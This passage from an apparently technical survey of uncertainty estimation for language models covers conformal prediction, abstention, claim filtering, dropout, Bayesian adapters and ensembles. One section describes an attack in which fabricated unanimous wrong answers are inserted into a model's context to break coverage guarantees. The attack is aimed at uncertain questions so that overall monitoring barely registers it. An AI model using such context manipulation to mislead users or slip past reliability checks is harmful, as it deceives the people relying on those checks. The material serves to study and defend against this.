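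The procedure has three thresholds, for quality, similarity and stopping, so the user tries many combinations rather than sorting a single list of scores. For each combination, the user counts the calibration questions whose final set has no acceptable answer, then computes how likely a count that low would be if the true miss rate were 10%. With 500 calibration questions, the probability of 38 or fewer misses would be about 4%, and of 45 or fewer about 25%. At a 5% tolerance, a combination with 38 misses passes but one with 45 does not, even though its observed miss rate of 9% is below 10%. Testing many combinations also requires a correction, explained below. Among the combinations that pass, the user picks one with small sets and few wasted samples.

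The method guarantees, with 95% probability over the choice of calibration questions, that at least 90% of new questions get a set with at least one acceptable answer. Quach and colleagues tested it on trivia questions, news summaries and chest X-ray reports, and the average miss rate never exceeded the target. On trivia, stopping rules that used the model's probabilities gave sets less than half as large, on average, as those from a rule that always took the same number of samples.

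Coverage can't exceed the share of questions for which the model produces an acceptable answer within 20 samples. If the model produces none for 15% of questions, 90% coverage is impossible and the procedure finds no valid thresholds. This happens on a question about Walter Matthau's first film, for example, if the model wrongly names *The Gangster* in every sample.

The guarantee also depends on how the user tests whether an answer is acceptable. If a strict test rejects some good answers but never accepts a bad one, the guarantee still holds for the answers' real quality, although the sets become larger than necessary. For trivia questions, Quach and colleagues required an exact match with a reference answer, ignoring articles, capital letters and punctuation.

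Gui, Jin and Ren (2024) object in *Conformal Alignment* that someone still has to work out which answer in the set is the good one. A user can accept sets with one answer and flag the rest, but, as with multiple choice, coverage does not measure selective risk, the error rate among accepted answers.

### Abstaining when sampled answers disagree

A system can instead give one answer or none. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024), Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues take the model's answer at zero temperature (without random sampling) and then sample ten more at random. The model judges which of the ten match the first answer, and the number of matches is the confidence score. If the score is below a threshold, the system says "I don't know."

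To set the threshold, the user counts the calibration questions that the system would answer wrongly. Abstentions don't count as errors. The user then takes the most permissive threshold for which

(number of wrong answers given + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 999 calibration questions and α = 0.05, the system may give at most 49 wrong answers on the calibration set. This limit comes from conformal risk control, which extends the coverage guarantee to other kinds of loss, provided the loss never rises as the threshold gets stricter. The number of wrong answers given meets this condition, but selective risk, the error rate among the answers given, doesn't. If a system gives 100 answers and five are wrong, a stricter threshold that withholds one right answer raises the error rate from 5% to 5.05%.

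The guarantee therefore limits wrong answers as a share of all questions asked. If a system has a limit of 5% and answers only a quarter of the questions, up to 20% of the answers it gives can be wrong, and this is the rate that would matter to a user who sees only the answers.

In Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues' tests with Google's Gemini Pro, the method kept the error rate within the limit. On a set of questions about sequences of events, some with long answers, counting matches led to far fewer abstentions than using the answer's log-probability. On short trivia answers, the two scores did about equally well.

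They also checked 100 answers to the questions about sequences of events by hand, to measure how far their automatic grading could be wrong. A standard word-overlap score (F1) misjudged 45 of them, and a version that counted only how many of the reference answer's words appeared misjudged 13. Asking the model to rate each answer's similarity to the reference answer from 1 to 10, with a threshold of 7, led to four mistakes. From this, they calculated that the true error rate could be up to five percentage points above the measured one, on average. A measured rate of 5% could therefore mean a true rate of 10%, and changing the abstention threshold would not correct this grading error.

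### Selecting answers from a batch

Someone who already has 1,000 answers and wants to know which to use can control the share of errors among the selected answers. Gui and colleagues do this in two stages. They first train a small model to predict whether an answer is acceptable, using features such as the uncertainty scores in the previous section. They then use separate calibration questions to compute a p-value for each new answer:

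p = (1 + number of wrong calibration answers predicted to be at least as good) / (n + 1)

The count includes only wrong answers, so a small p-value means that few wrong calibration answers had a prediction at least as good as this answer's. With 999 calibration questions, an answer has a p-value of 0.004 if three wrong calibration answers had an equal or better prediction.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for testing many hypotheses at once, then chooses the cut-off. It sorts the m p-values and finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most αk/m. The user accepts the k answers with the smallest p-values. Suppose there are ten answers, α is 0.1, and the p-values are 0.004, 0.011, 0.018, 0.035, 0.047, 0.090, 0.150, 0.210, 0.260 and 0.290. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on. The fifth p-value is below its limit of 0.05, but all later ones are above theirs,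 so the user accepts five answers.

If the calibration and new cases are exchangeable, the expected share of wrong answers among those accepted is at most α. This is an average over many batches, and a batch with no accepted answers counts as having no errors. If half of all batches had no accepted answers and 20% of the accepted answers were wrong in each of the others, the average would be 10%. The cut-off depends on the whole batch, so the procedure doesn't suit a chatbot that must decide about each answer as it comes.

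Gui and colleagues applied the method to X-ray reports and to questions answered by two open models with 13 billion weights. In the main question-answering experiments, they used 70% of the labelled questions to train and tune the predictor and 30% for calibration. The number of answers the procedure can accept depends on how often the model is right and how well the predictor separates right answers from wrong ones.

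### Bounding the error rate among accepted answers

For a system that handles questions one at a time, the direct remedy is to look only at the accepted calibration answers and count the errors. If the calibration questions are independent draws from the same source as the new ones, and the threshold was fixed in advance, the number of errors among n accepted answers follows a binomial distribution. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, use this to compute an upper bound on selective risk, known as the Clopper–Pearson bound:

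upper bound = the largest error rate R for which P(Binomial(n, R) ≤ observed errors) is at least δ

If none of 300 accepted answers is wrong and δ = 0.05, the upper bound R on the selective risk satisfies (1 − R)^300 = 0.05, so R = 0.0099. The user can be 95% confident that the selective risk is at most about 1%. With no errors in n accepted answers, the bound at this δ is roughly 3/n.

A user normally tries several thresholds and keeps the one that accepts the most answers while meeting the target. This weakens the guarantee, because each threshold has a chance of looking better than it is. If 20 thresholds all had error rates just above the target and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would pass would be 64%. In practice, the chance is lower because the results overlap, since they come from the same questions, but it can still be well above 5%. The simplest correction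 is to divide δ by the number of thresholds, K. With 20 thresholds, each bound uses δ = 0.0025 instead of 0.05.

| Errors among 300 accepted answers | Observed error rate | 95% bound, one threshold | 95% bound, 20 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 8 | 2.7% | 4.8% | 6.4% |
| 15 | 5.0% | 7.6% | 9.6% |

A user who observes an error rate of 5% therefore can't promise that the true rate is at most 5%. With one threshold and 300 accepted answers, the user can make that promise only if at most eight of the answers are wrong.

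The user can avoid the correction in two ways. One is to choose the threshold on one half of the labelled questions and compute the bound on the other half. The other is fixed-sequence testing, in which the user lists the thresholds from strictest to loosest, tests each at the full 5% level, and stops at the first failure. A bad threshold can then get through only if the first bad one on the list passes, which has a probability of at most 5%. The list should not start too strictly, because with ten accepted answers and no errors, the bound is still 26% and testing would stop immediately. Certifying a 5% error rate takes at least 59 accepted answers, even if all of them are right.

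Dong and Shinnou prove their guarantee with the δ/K correction but leave it out of their experiments, saying that they use fixed-sequence testing. However, their pseudocode, which the proof does not cover, tries every calibration score as a threshold and keeps the loosest one that passes, even if stricter ones failed.

The experiments still give an idea of how many answers the thresholds accept. Dong and Shinnou scored answers to trivia questions by semantic entropy, computed from ten samples, and averaged the results over 100 random splits into calibration and test questions. The table covers five of their seven models. The last column counts the splits in which no threshold met the 5% target, and the acceptance rates exclude those splits.

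| Model | Error rate with no flags | Accepted, 10% target | Accepted, 5% target | Splits with no threshold, 5% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 99.9% | 62.1% | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% | 93.7% | 71.6% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.5% | 83.3% | 39.0% | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 51.7% | 23.8% | 34 |
| Vicuna 7B | 16.9% | 56.7% | 29.9% | 99 |

Llama 3.1 8B made more errors than Qwen2.5-14B but had more answers accepted at the 5% target, so semantic entropy must have separated its right and wrong answers better among the most confident answers. Vicuna 7B almost never met the target. No calibration method can fix this, because the score doesn't isolate a large enough group of answers with few enough errors.

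When few splits produce a threshold, those that do often do so by chance. On a set of common-sense questions, Vicuna 13B had a valid threshold at the 5% target in only 14 of 100 splits, and the error rate on the test questions averaged 5.5% in those splits. Dong and Shinnou also counted a trivia answer as right if its sentence similarity to the reference was above 0.6. This test could easily accept "15 games" when the reference is "25 games", so the true error rates may be higher.

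### Fixing the acceptance rate first

A team that can check only a limited number of answers may prefer to choose the acceptance rate and then find the resulting selective risk. In *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) set the threshold at the conformal quantile of the uncertainty scores of all calibration answers, right or wrong. A new answer then falls below the threshold at the chosen rate, say 50%. They combine this rate with the share of right answers below the threshold to get a lower bound on accuracy among the accepted answers.

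Suppose the model gets 600 of 1,000 calibration questions right, and the threshold accepts 500 answers, of which 420 are right. The formula of Xu and colleagues gives a lower bound of 83.8%, almost the same as the observed 84%. It barely allows for sampling error because it treats the model's 60% accuracy on the calibration questions as its true accuracy. The binomial method gives a 95% lower bound of about 81%, so the formula's result is better read as an estimate than as a lower bound.

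They also propose a new uncertainty score that measures how strongly the layers thought to store facts change the model's internal representation of the text, and whether the result points in a direction typical of right answers. With Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, the score had an AUROC of 0.83 on a set of web search questions, compared with 0.80 for the best alternative, and 0.86 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.70. Part of this advantage may come from training, since 80% of the labelled questions were used to build the score and most of the alternatives need no labels. Accuracy among accepted answers averaged 75.0% over six question sets, which was the best of the methods compared but still left a quarter of accepted answers wrong.

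### Deleting doubtful claims from long answers

A biography may contain 20 true statements and one false one, so accepting or rejecting the whole text wastes information. Mohri and Hashimoto proposed a method in 2024, called conformal factuality, that removes individual claims instead. The user splits each answer into short claims that can be checked separately and gives each claim a confidence score. The threshold comes from calibration answers whose claims have all been checked:

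1. For each calibration answer, find the highest confidence of any false claim. If there are no false claims, use zero.
2. Sort these numbers and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, with the usual k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉.
3. In a new answer, delete every claim whose confidence is at or below the threshold.

Suppose there are 99 calibration answers and the target is 80%. The threshold is then the 80th smallest number, say 0.72. A new answer has five claims with confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.30, so the procedure keeps the first two and deletes the other three. If only the claim at 0.60 was false, the procedure has also deleted two true claims, and a threshold of 0.60 would have been enough for this answer. If instead the claim at 0.90 was false, it stays in the text, and the answer is one of the 20% that may fail under the guarantee.

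The ranking argument for prediction sets also applies here, with each answer scored by the highest confidence given to any of its false claims. For at least 80% of new answers, this score is at or below the threshold, so removing every claim at or below the threshold leaves only true ones. An answer with no remaining claims also counts as a success, so a procedure can meet its target by deleting nearly everything.

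Requiring every remaining claim to be true is a strict standard. If an answer has ten claims and each has an independent 95% chance of being true, all ten are true only about 60% of the time. Raising that to 80% requires deleting claims, and if the confidence score is weak, many of the deleted claims will be true.

Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues measured this loss in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026). They generated 300 long answers in each of eight categories, such as biographies, cities and inventions, and had GPT-4o label the claims. With Mistral 7B and a target of 80%, the standard method deleted about 84% of all claims and 82% of the true ones, leaving an average of 3.7 claims per answer. With Gemma 3 12B, it deleted 81% of the true claims and left an average of 4.6 claims per answer.

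The confidence scores explain much of this. Rubashevskii and colleagues compared how well six scores ranked false claims, using the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect. For Mistral, a random score got 0.189 and the best one got 0.360. Labelling errors may add to the loss. In a check of 40 claims against human judgments, most of GPT-4o's errors were true claims labelled false, and such errors tend to raise the threshold.

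Deleting the claims below the threshold can leave an answer that is true but contains little information. Gui and colleagues warn that changing answers to make them factual can also make them vague. A user who wants to keep the content can mark the claims below the threshold as doubtful instead of deleting them. The guarantee for the unmarked claims stays the same, and a reader can still look up the others.

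### Thresholds that depend on the prompt

A single threshold for all topics leads to uneven coverage. In the experiments with Gemma, the standard method's answers were free of false claims 88% of the time for movies but 65% for artworks, against a target of 80%. Setting a separate threshold for each category fixes this if the user knows the category of every prompt. In 2024, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès combined a guarantee for groups chosen in advance with a procedure for improving the claim scores.

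Rubashevskii and colleagues adjust the threshold to each prompt without using categories. They convert the prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and train a small network to predict from these numbers how strict the threshold needs to be. They then divide each claim's uncertainty by this prediction and use separate answers to calibrate a single threshold for the resulting ratio. Suppose the network predicts 0.4 for a question about an invention and 0.2 for one about a landmark, and the calibrated threshold is 0.9. The limits on uncertainty are then 0.36 and 0.18, so a claim with an uncertainty of 0.3 stays in the answer about the invention but is removed from the one about the landmark.

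The table gives the average gap between coverage and the 80% target over the eight categories, in percentage points.

| Method | Uses category labels | Mistral 7B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | No | 3.60 | 6.45 |
| Prompt-adaptive threshold | No | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Method of Cherian, Gibbs and Candès | Yes | 1.63 | 2.12 |
| Separate threshold for each category | Yes | 0.33 | 0.50 |

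The prompt-adaptive method removed most of the unevenness without being given the categories. The method of Cherian, Gibbs and Candès tended to exceed the target, because a guarantee for every group can make thresholds cautious when data are limited.

Adapting the threshold preserved little extra content. The share of true claims deleted fell from 82.2% to 82.0% for Mistral and from 81.3% to 80.7% for Gemma. The method mainly moves deletions from topics where a single threshold is too strict to topics where it is too lenient. Coverage also varied more from one random split to the next, partly because training the network uses some of the labelled answers. The formal guarantee still holds only on average over all prompts.

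### When the context changes the model's scores

All these guarantees require new cases to be exchangeable with the calibration cases, an assumption that can fail in several additional ways with language models. The most familiar is a change of topic. When Kumar and colleagues set the threshold on high school computer science questions and used it for business ethics, coverage fell from the 90% target to about 83%. The differences were smaller between similar subjects, such as anatomy and clinical knowledge. The assumption can also fail in conversations, because each prompt depends on the ones before it, so Quach and colleagues exclude them from their guarantee.

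A new model version, a reworded prompt template or a different sampling temperature can also shift every probability, and so change the scores, even if the questions stay the same. A threshold calibrated for the old setup then no longer has a guarantee. Text added to the prompt from other sources can have the same effect, even if the model and the template are fixed.

Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, demonstrated this for systems in which models read each other's answers. They calibrated four open models with 7 to 9 billion weights on multiple-choice questions that each model answered alone. Then they asked the same kinds of question after a made-up conversation in which the other participants all gave the same wrong answer, in messages such as "Mary: I think this answer is (B)."

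When the other participants unanimously gave a wrong answer, coverage fell from 90% to 74%, and with a 95% target it fell to about 86%. Coverage rose above the target when they disagreed with each other or all gave the right answer. The effect was no smaller on a wider range of tasks, with coverage falling to 69.8% across six models and seven types of task.

With each model's threshold set separately for 90% coverage, coverage under pressure was 61% for Qwen2.5-7B, 72% for Llama 3.1 8B, 74% for Mistral 7B and 90% for Gemma 2 9B. Confidence before the conversation predicted these differences poorly. Qwen and Gemma were almost equally confident when answering alone, but the conversation lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 0.75 for Qwen and 0.15 for Gemma. The share of answers that flipped under pressure ranked the models fairly well, and users can measure it before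 choosing a model.

An attacker can do more damage by choosing which questions to target. Hu and Su averaged the four models' probabilities, as in an ensemble, and applied the pressure only to the 10% of questions on which the average was least confident. An attacker can do this without knowing the right answers. Coverage on those questions fell from 92% to 52%, but coverage over all questions fell only from 90% to 86%, a drop that someone monitoring overall coverage could easily miss. Averaging gave little protection because all four models received the same conversation and their probabilities shifted in the same direction.

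Flagging can also miss wrong answers. When Hu and Su applied pressure on all questions, the conversation changed the averaged top answer from right to wrong in some cases. In 12% of these cases, the wrong answer was the only one in the prediction set, so a rule that accepts single-answer sets would have accepted it. The figure was 71% for Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model they tested and the most confident when answering alone.

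Weighting the calibration cases, the usual remedy for a shift in the inputs, doesn't help because the questions are the same as before, so every weight equals 1. If the input also included the conversation, the weights would depend on how often each conversation occurs, which an attacker can change at will.

Calibrating on answers given under the same pressure restored coverage to 90%, but it requires the user to anticipate the attack. It also increased the average set size under pressure from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. Only 3.6% of questions had a single-answer set, compared with 44.6% for the original system without pressure, so the recalibrated system maintained its coverage by flagging almost every question.

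## Using dropout and Bayesian adapters in language models

Repeated sampling leaves a language model's weights fixed, while MC dropout and Bayesian adapters vary them without requiring several large models. MC dropout uses random masks, and a Bayesian adapter treats a small set of added weights as random.

### Scoring one answer under many masks

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. A dropout mask in the attention part cuts the links between a token and some of the others, while a mask in the feed-forward part switches off hidden units. The dropout rate can differ between parts of the model. *UAT-LITE* (2026) uses 0.1 for the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent the input tokens), 0.2 for attention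 and 0.3 for feed-forward layers. Masks can also go in an adapter.

To decide whether to flag one answer, the user can proceed as follows:

1. Generate the answer with dropout off.
2. Switch dropout on and run the question and the finished answer through the model T times, with new masks each time. Record the probabilities at each answer token.
3. Compute a score, such as the average log-probability of the answer over the T passes, the variance of that log-probability, or the disagreement at each token.
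4. Flag the answer if the score is on the wrong side of a threshold chosen on labelled questions.

Suppose the model wrote that Matija Radović played 15 games. Under three dropout masks, the model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 to "15", with the rest on "25". The average probability of "15" is 0.6, and the disagreement between the masks is 0.42 bits.

When rescoring an existing answer, the model can process all its tokens in a single pass, so T = 10 adds ten passes. The alternative is to generate a new answer under each mask and compare the answers by meaning. With 200-token answers, that takes 2,000 smaller passes, one for each new token. Rescoring takes less computation but keeps the original text fixed, so if a chain of reasoning contains a mistake, the final number may follow from that mistake under every mask.

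The user also has to decide how long to keep each dropout mask. In Bayesian averaging, each setting of the weights is a complete network, so one mask should apply to the whole answer. Standard dropout draws a new mask for every token, which averages away much of the variation. If a mask would shift every token's log-probability by the same random amount, the length-normalized score of a 20-token answer has 20 times as much variance with one fixed mask as with a new mask for each token. *Dropout-GRPO* (2026), which uses dropout when training models to reason, shares one mask across the tokens of an answer and regenerates it from a stored random seed.

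A threshold chosen for one dropout rate doesn't carry over to another. In *Distilling What Matters*, Sengupta, Seth and Chakraborty (2026) instead compare each score with a running quantile of past scores to skip unreliable examples when one model learns from another. Applied to answers, this rule would control the acceptance rate but not the selective risk.

### Evidence from models trained with dropout

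Some of the best evidence for dropout comes from machine translation and predates the current generation of language models. *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation* (Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues, 2020) used translation models trained with a dropout rate of 0.3 and kept the same rate for 30 passes at prediction time. Professional translators rated 1,000 test sentences for each of six language pairs. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the ratings.

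| Translation | Log-probability, no dropout | Token entropy, no dropout | Average log-probability, dropout | Variance, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinhala to English | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Nepali to English | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| Estonian to English | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Romanian to English | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| English to German | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
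| English to Chinese | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.23 |

For every language pair, averaging the log-probability over dropout masks did better than the plain log-probability, and the variance alone did worse because it doesn't measure how probable the translation is. A bad translation that is equally improbable under every mask has zero variance. For Sinhala, token entropy from a single pass did about as well as 30 passes with dropout.

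Generating new translations under each mask also worked well. For an Estonian sentence about fishing in Lake Tanganyika, the model produced nonsense about a silver thread and a candle. Under other masks, the thread became a silver bullet, and one version mentioned a chicken's gavel. A good translation changed only slightly in wording. Dropout also made the model less confident on unfamiliar text. Its average log-probability fell from −0.59 on familiar text to −0.69 on unfamiliar text. Without dropout, it barely changed, from −0.440 to −0.445.

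In *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference* (March 2026), Caiado and Hahsler tested how dropout affects the accuracy of 19 transformers, mostly versions of BERT and GPT-2, with at most 355 million weights. They fine-tuned each model on 800 true-or-false items and ran 100 passes on 200 others. Half the items proposed an answer to a factual question, and half proposed a continuation of an everyday scene.

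With a dropout rate of 0.1, ten of the 19 models were less accurate than with dropout off. A version of RoBERTa already specialized for question answering was the worst affected, with accuracy falling from 73.5% to 49.7%, no better than guessing. Raising the rate from 0.1 to 0.6 throughout the network cut average accuracy on factual items from 79.2% to 53.3%, while accuracy on everyday scenes stayed near 50%. Caiado and Hahsler conclude that dropout disrupts memory much more than reasoning. But accuracy on the scenes was only 50.8% with dropout off, which is close to guessing, so dropout could hardly lower it.

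These losses are a good reason to generate answers with dropout off and use the masks only for scoring. The study doesn't show whether dropout can detect errors, because it didn't compare the spread on right answers with the spread on wrong ones. It also measured the accuracy of individual passes, whereas MC dropout averages the passes before choosing an answer, which can recover some of the lost accuracy.

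### Large models trained without dropout

The Bayesian argument for dropout applies only to networks trained with dropout. This training lowers the average loss over random masks, so the masked networks all fit the data reasonably well. Many large language models were trained without dropout.

Dropout prevents overfitting, which is a smaller problem when a model sees each text only once, as is common in pretraining today. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) trained BERT and two Pythia models (160 million and 1.4 billion weights) at several dropout rates. The models trained without dropout predicted text better and scored higher on tests of grammar and question answering.

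Developers had already been moving away from dropout. According to Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Drop Dropout*, GPT-3 and OPT kept dropout in pretraining, PaLM used it only in fine-tuning, and the developers of LLaMA-style models no longer document any use of it. *Dropout-GRPO* adds that models such as Qwen2.5 typically train at scales where dropout is often disabled. Users therefore can't assume that an open-weight model was pretrained with dropout unless its developers report a rate. A dropout setting in the model's configuration file is weak evidence that dropout was used, because the rate may have been zero.

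Switching dropout on in a model trained without it tests how much an answer changes when random parts of the network are disabled, but it does not sample from a Bayesian posterior. Fine-tuning with dropout makes the Bayesian argument valid only for the weights that fine-tuning changes. *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) uses dropout and weight decay to fine-tune the router, the part of some models that chooses which sub-networks process each token. The Bayesian argument therefore covers that choice but not the sub-networks themselves.

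Dropout may return to pretraining as a way to save computation. Elhoushi and colleagues ran more than 2,400 training experiments in which the model skipped whole layers at random. With the right settings, this saved up to 25% of the training computation with a similar or lower loss. A model trained this way would have learned to work with layers missing, but the researchers didn't test whether skipping layers reveals errors.

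### Perturbation tests against simpler scores

A perturbation test can still be useful if wrong answers change more than right ones. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*, rule out the Bayesian use of dropout because many popular language models don't include it. Instead, they add a small random number to each feed-forward unit in roughly the top third of the layers. They draw the noise once per answer and reuse it in every chosen layer, because noise drawn separately for each layer might cancel out.

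Liu and colleagues sampled ten answers per question, with and without noise, and used the entropy of the answers as the uncertainty score. Noise raised the AUROC in all 18 combinations of six models and three question sets, although one gain was negligible. The gains were 2 to 7 percentage points on grade-school maths problems and at most 2 on trivia. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 1.0 gave no comparable improvement, so the benefit came not just from more random answers. They describe the noise as sampling from an approximate posterior, but they chose its size using validation questions instead of deriving it from the training data. The results support using noise to detect errors, whether or not the method counts as Bayesian.

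The evidence for dropout itself is weaker. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) compared it with five simpler scores on maths problems, using five open models with 3 to 8 billion weights. They kept the model's reasoning and answer fixed, measured the disagreement at each token of the final number, and used one minus the disagreement as the confidence. The estimate stabilised after about five passes.

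Dropout had the lowest calibration error for all five models on the hardest of the three problem sets, but in only one of the ten comparisons on the other two. For Llama 3.1 8B on grade-school problems, its calibration error was 14.9%, compared with 5.3% for the average token probability, which needs no extra passes. For P(True), Ma and colleagues appended the question about truth to the original output instead of starting a new prompt, which cut the extra tokens to process by 88% with similar calibration.

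Dropout's success on the hard problems may be mostly due to tuning. Ma and colleagues chose the dropout rate separately for each model and problem set, using 100 labelled problems. For Llama 3.1 8B on grade-school problems, raising the rate from 0.10 to 0.15 increased the calibration error on those 100 problems from 15.9% to 51.0%. A higher rate generally lowers confidence, so tuning can bring average confidence close to average accuracy without separating right answers from wrong ones.

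The Brier scores fit this explanation. In ten of 12 comparisons across four of the models, always stating the model's average accuracy, as forecaster A did, would have given a better Brier score than dropout. The 100 labelled problems would have been enough to estimate that average. Dropout might still rank answers usefully, but anyone considering it should first check that its AUROC on their own questions beats that of a single-pass score.

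### What is random in a Bayesian adapter

Fine-tuning offers another place to apply Bayesian methods. A LoRA adapter leaves the original weight matrix W₀ frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + B × A

With a rank of 8, B has eight columns and A has eight rows. Adapters of this size for Llama 3.1 8B have about 4.5 million trainable weights in total, so a distribution over them is much more practical than one over all 8 billion weights. The methods differ in what they make random.

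| Method | What is random | How the method sets the randomness |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace-LoRA | The adapter weights, with a bell curve around their trained values | After fine-tuning, from how sharply the loss curves around those values |
| BLoB (Bayesian low-rank adaptation by backpropagation) | The matrix A, with a bell curve | By learning means and variances during fine-tuning |
| Training-free Bayesianization (TFB) | The weights of an existing adapter, with a simple bell curve | By searching for a suitable spread, without further training |
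| DALorRA | Which components of the adapter are active | By learning a probability for each component during fine-tuning |

DALorRA, which Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, is the closest to dropout. The product B × A is a sum of r simple components, each made from one column of B and one row of A. DALorRA multiplies each component by a random switch:

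W = W₀ + z₁ b₁ a₁ + … + z_r b_r a_r, where each z_j is 1 with a learned probability and 0 otherwise

Training learns these probabilities with a variational objective and smoothly varying switches, as in concrete dropout. The values in A and B remain point estimates. For a new question, the user averages the predictions from ten random settings of the switches.

Learning the probabilities seems to matter, because when Zhang and colleagues switched off a fixed number of components at random instead, the results were worse than DALorRA's even with the best number. The best number also varied between question sets.

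### Accuracy, calibration and cost

Zhang and colleagues compared these methods on Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows results for adapters trained on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and tested on more questions of the same kind and on college physics.

| Method | OpenBookQA, accuracy | OpenBookQA, calibration error | Physics, accuracy | Physics, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
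| Ordinary LoRA | 87.9% | 9.8% | 42.4% | 38.4% |
| MC dropout | 87.2% | 9.8% | 46.5% | 33.1% |
| Ensemble of adapters | 87.4% | 8.2% | 44.4% | 26.8% |
| Laplace-LoRA | 87.9% | 8.9% | 46.2% | 13.2% |
| BLoB | 87.7% | 3.4% | 47.0% | 12.3% |
| TFB | 88.2% | 4.5% | 46.6% | 16.3% |
| DALorRA | 88.2% | 3.1% | 47.2% | 15.5% |

On familiar questions, accuracy was nearly the same for every method, but BLoB, TFB and DALorRA had less than half the calibration error of ordinary LoRA. MC dropout made no difference to it. DALorRA had the lowest calibration error in seven of the ten settings tested, though not on college physics or chemistry. Laplace-LoRA had the lowest on a small set of questions about what a pronoun refers to, at 4.2% against 17.0% for ordinary LoRA. But on OpenBookQA its probabilities were worse than ordinary LoRA's by another measure, log-loss (0.94 against 0.61).

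The main drawback is slower prediction. On one question set, evaluation with ten samples took about ten times as long with BLoB as with ordinary LoRA, and eight times as long with DALorRA. BLoB added 2.1 million trainable parameters and made training 6% slower. DALorRA added only 520 and trained 28% faster than ordinary LoRA, though it used 19% more memory. Replacing the random switches with their learned probabilities brings prediction time close to that of ordinary LoRA. Calibration remained competitive in this version, but it makes only one pass, so there is no disagreement between samples to use as an uncertainty score.

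Nearly all these tests use short classification questions, where the answer is one token from a fixed list. The exception is a trivia test with free-text answers, where confidence was the share of sampled responses that matched exactly. The AUROC was 0.821 for DALorRA, 0.819 for BLoB and 0.807 for TFB. The gap between DALorRA and BLoB is smaller than the variation between runs. The comparison also omits ordinary LoRA with repeated sampling, so it can't separate the benefit of random weights from the benefit of drawing several answers.

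### Gaps in the frozen model

An adapter's posterior describes how well the fine-tuning examples determine a few million added weights, but not the uncertainty in the billions of frozen weights, where most of the model's factual knowledge comes from. If the model wrongly learned in pretraining that Radović played 15 games, and the adapter was trained on science questions, every sampled adapter starts from that mistake. Switching off all of DALorRA's components would restore the original model and its original answer.

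Random adapter weights can still lower a model's confidence on unfamiliar subjects, as the physics results show. But even there, the best method's probabilities were off by 12 percentage points on average. On trivia, where most errors come from gaps in pretraining, Taparia and colleagues found that differences between five adapters detected wrong answers no better than chance. A Bayesian adapter is therefore better suited to a narrow task learned through fine-tuning, such as classifying documents, than to flagging false statements.

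## Building ensembles of language models

Unlike a Bayesian adapter, an ensemble of separately trained models varies all the weights, but training several large language models is expensive. Cheaper methods let the members share more of their training, and the shared training can't contribute to disagreement between their predictions.

| Ensemble of M members | Training needed | Memory in use | What the members share |
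|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pretraining runs | M full runs | M large models | Data, architecture and training method |
| Late branches | One run up to the branch, then M continuations | M large models | All of the above and the early training |
| LoRA adapters | M short fine-tuning runs | One large model and M adapters | Nearly all the weights |
| Different released models | None | M large models, or access to M services | Much of the public text they learned from |
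| Distilled draft models | M small models | One large model and M small ones | The large model's answers, which they learn to imitate |

Adapters save memory but not much computation per answer, because the large model still has to run once with each adapter.

### Disagreement over tokens and whole answers

*Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (Malinin and Gales, 2020) shows how to measure an ensemble's disagreement about text. At each token, a language model is a classifier with the vocabulary as its classes, so the usual disagreement formula applies. Averaging the result over an answer's tokens gives a token-level score. An exact sequence-level score would need every member's probability for every possible answer, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000^20 answers of 20 tokens. Malinin and Gales therefore estimate this score from the answers the ensemble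 generates.

Two of their scores can be computed for a single answer of L tokens:

total uncertainty = −(1/L) log P(answer)

disagreement = (1/L) × [log P(answer) − (1/M) Σ log P_m(answer)]

P_m(answer) is the probability that member m gives the answer, and P(answer) is the ensemble's probability. This kind of disagreement, called reverse mutual information, is closely related to the mutual information used so far. Suppose three models give a one-token answer probabilities of 0.55, 0.04 and 0.01. The average is 0.2, so the total uncertainty is 1.61 nats, and the disagreement is 1.20 nats. If all three models had each given it 0.2, the total uncertainty would be the same but the disagreement would be zero.

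An ensemble can average its members' probabilities at each token or over the whole answer, and the two methods can give different results. If one member gives each token of a two-token answer a probability of 0.9 and another gives each 0.1, averaging at each token yields 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while averaging over the whole answer yields (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41. Whole-answer averaging is closer to the Bayesian idea that one network produced all the tokens, but in the experiments, token-by-token averaging produced slightly better translations and mostly better uncertainty scores.

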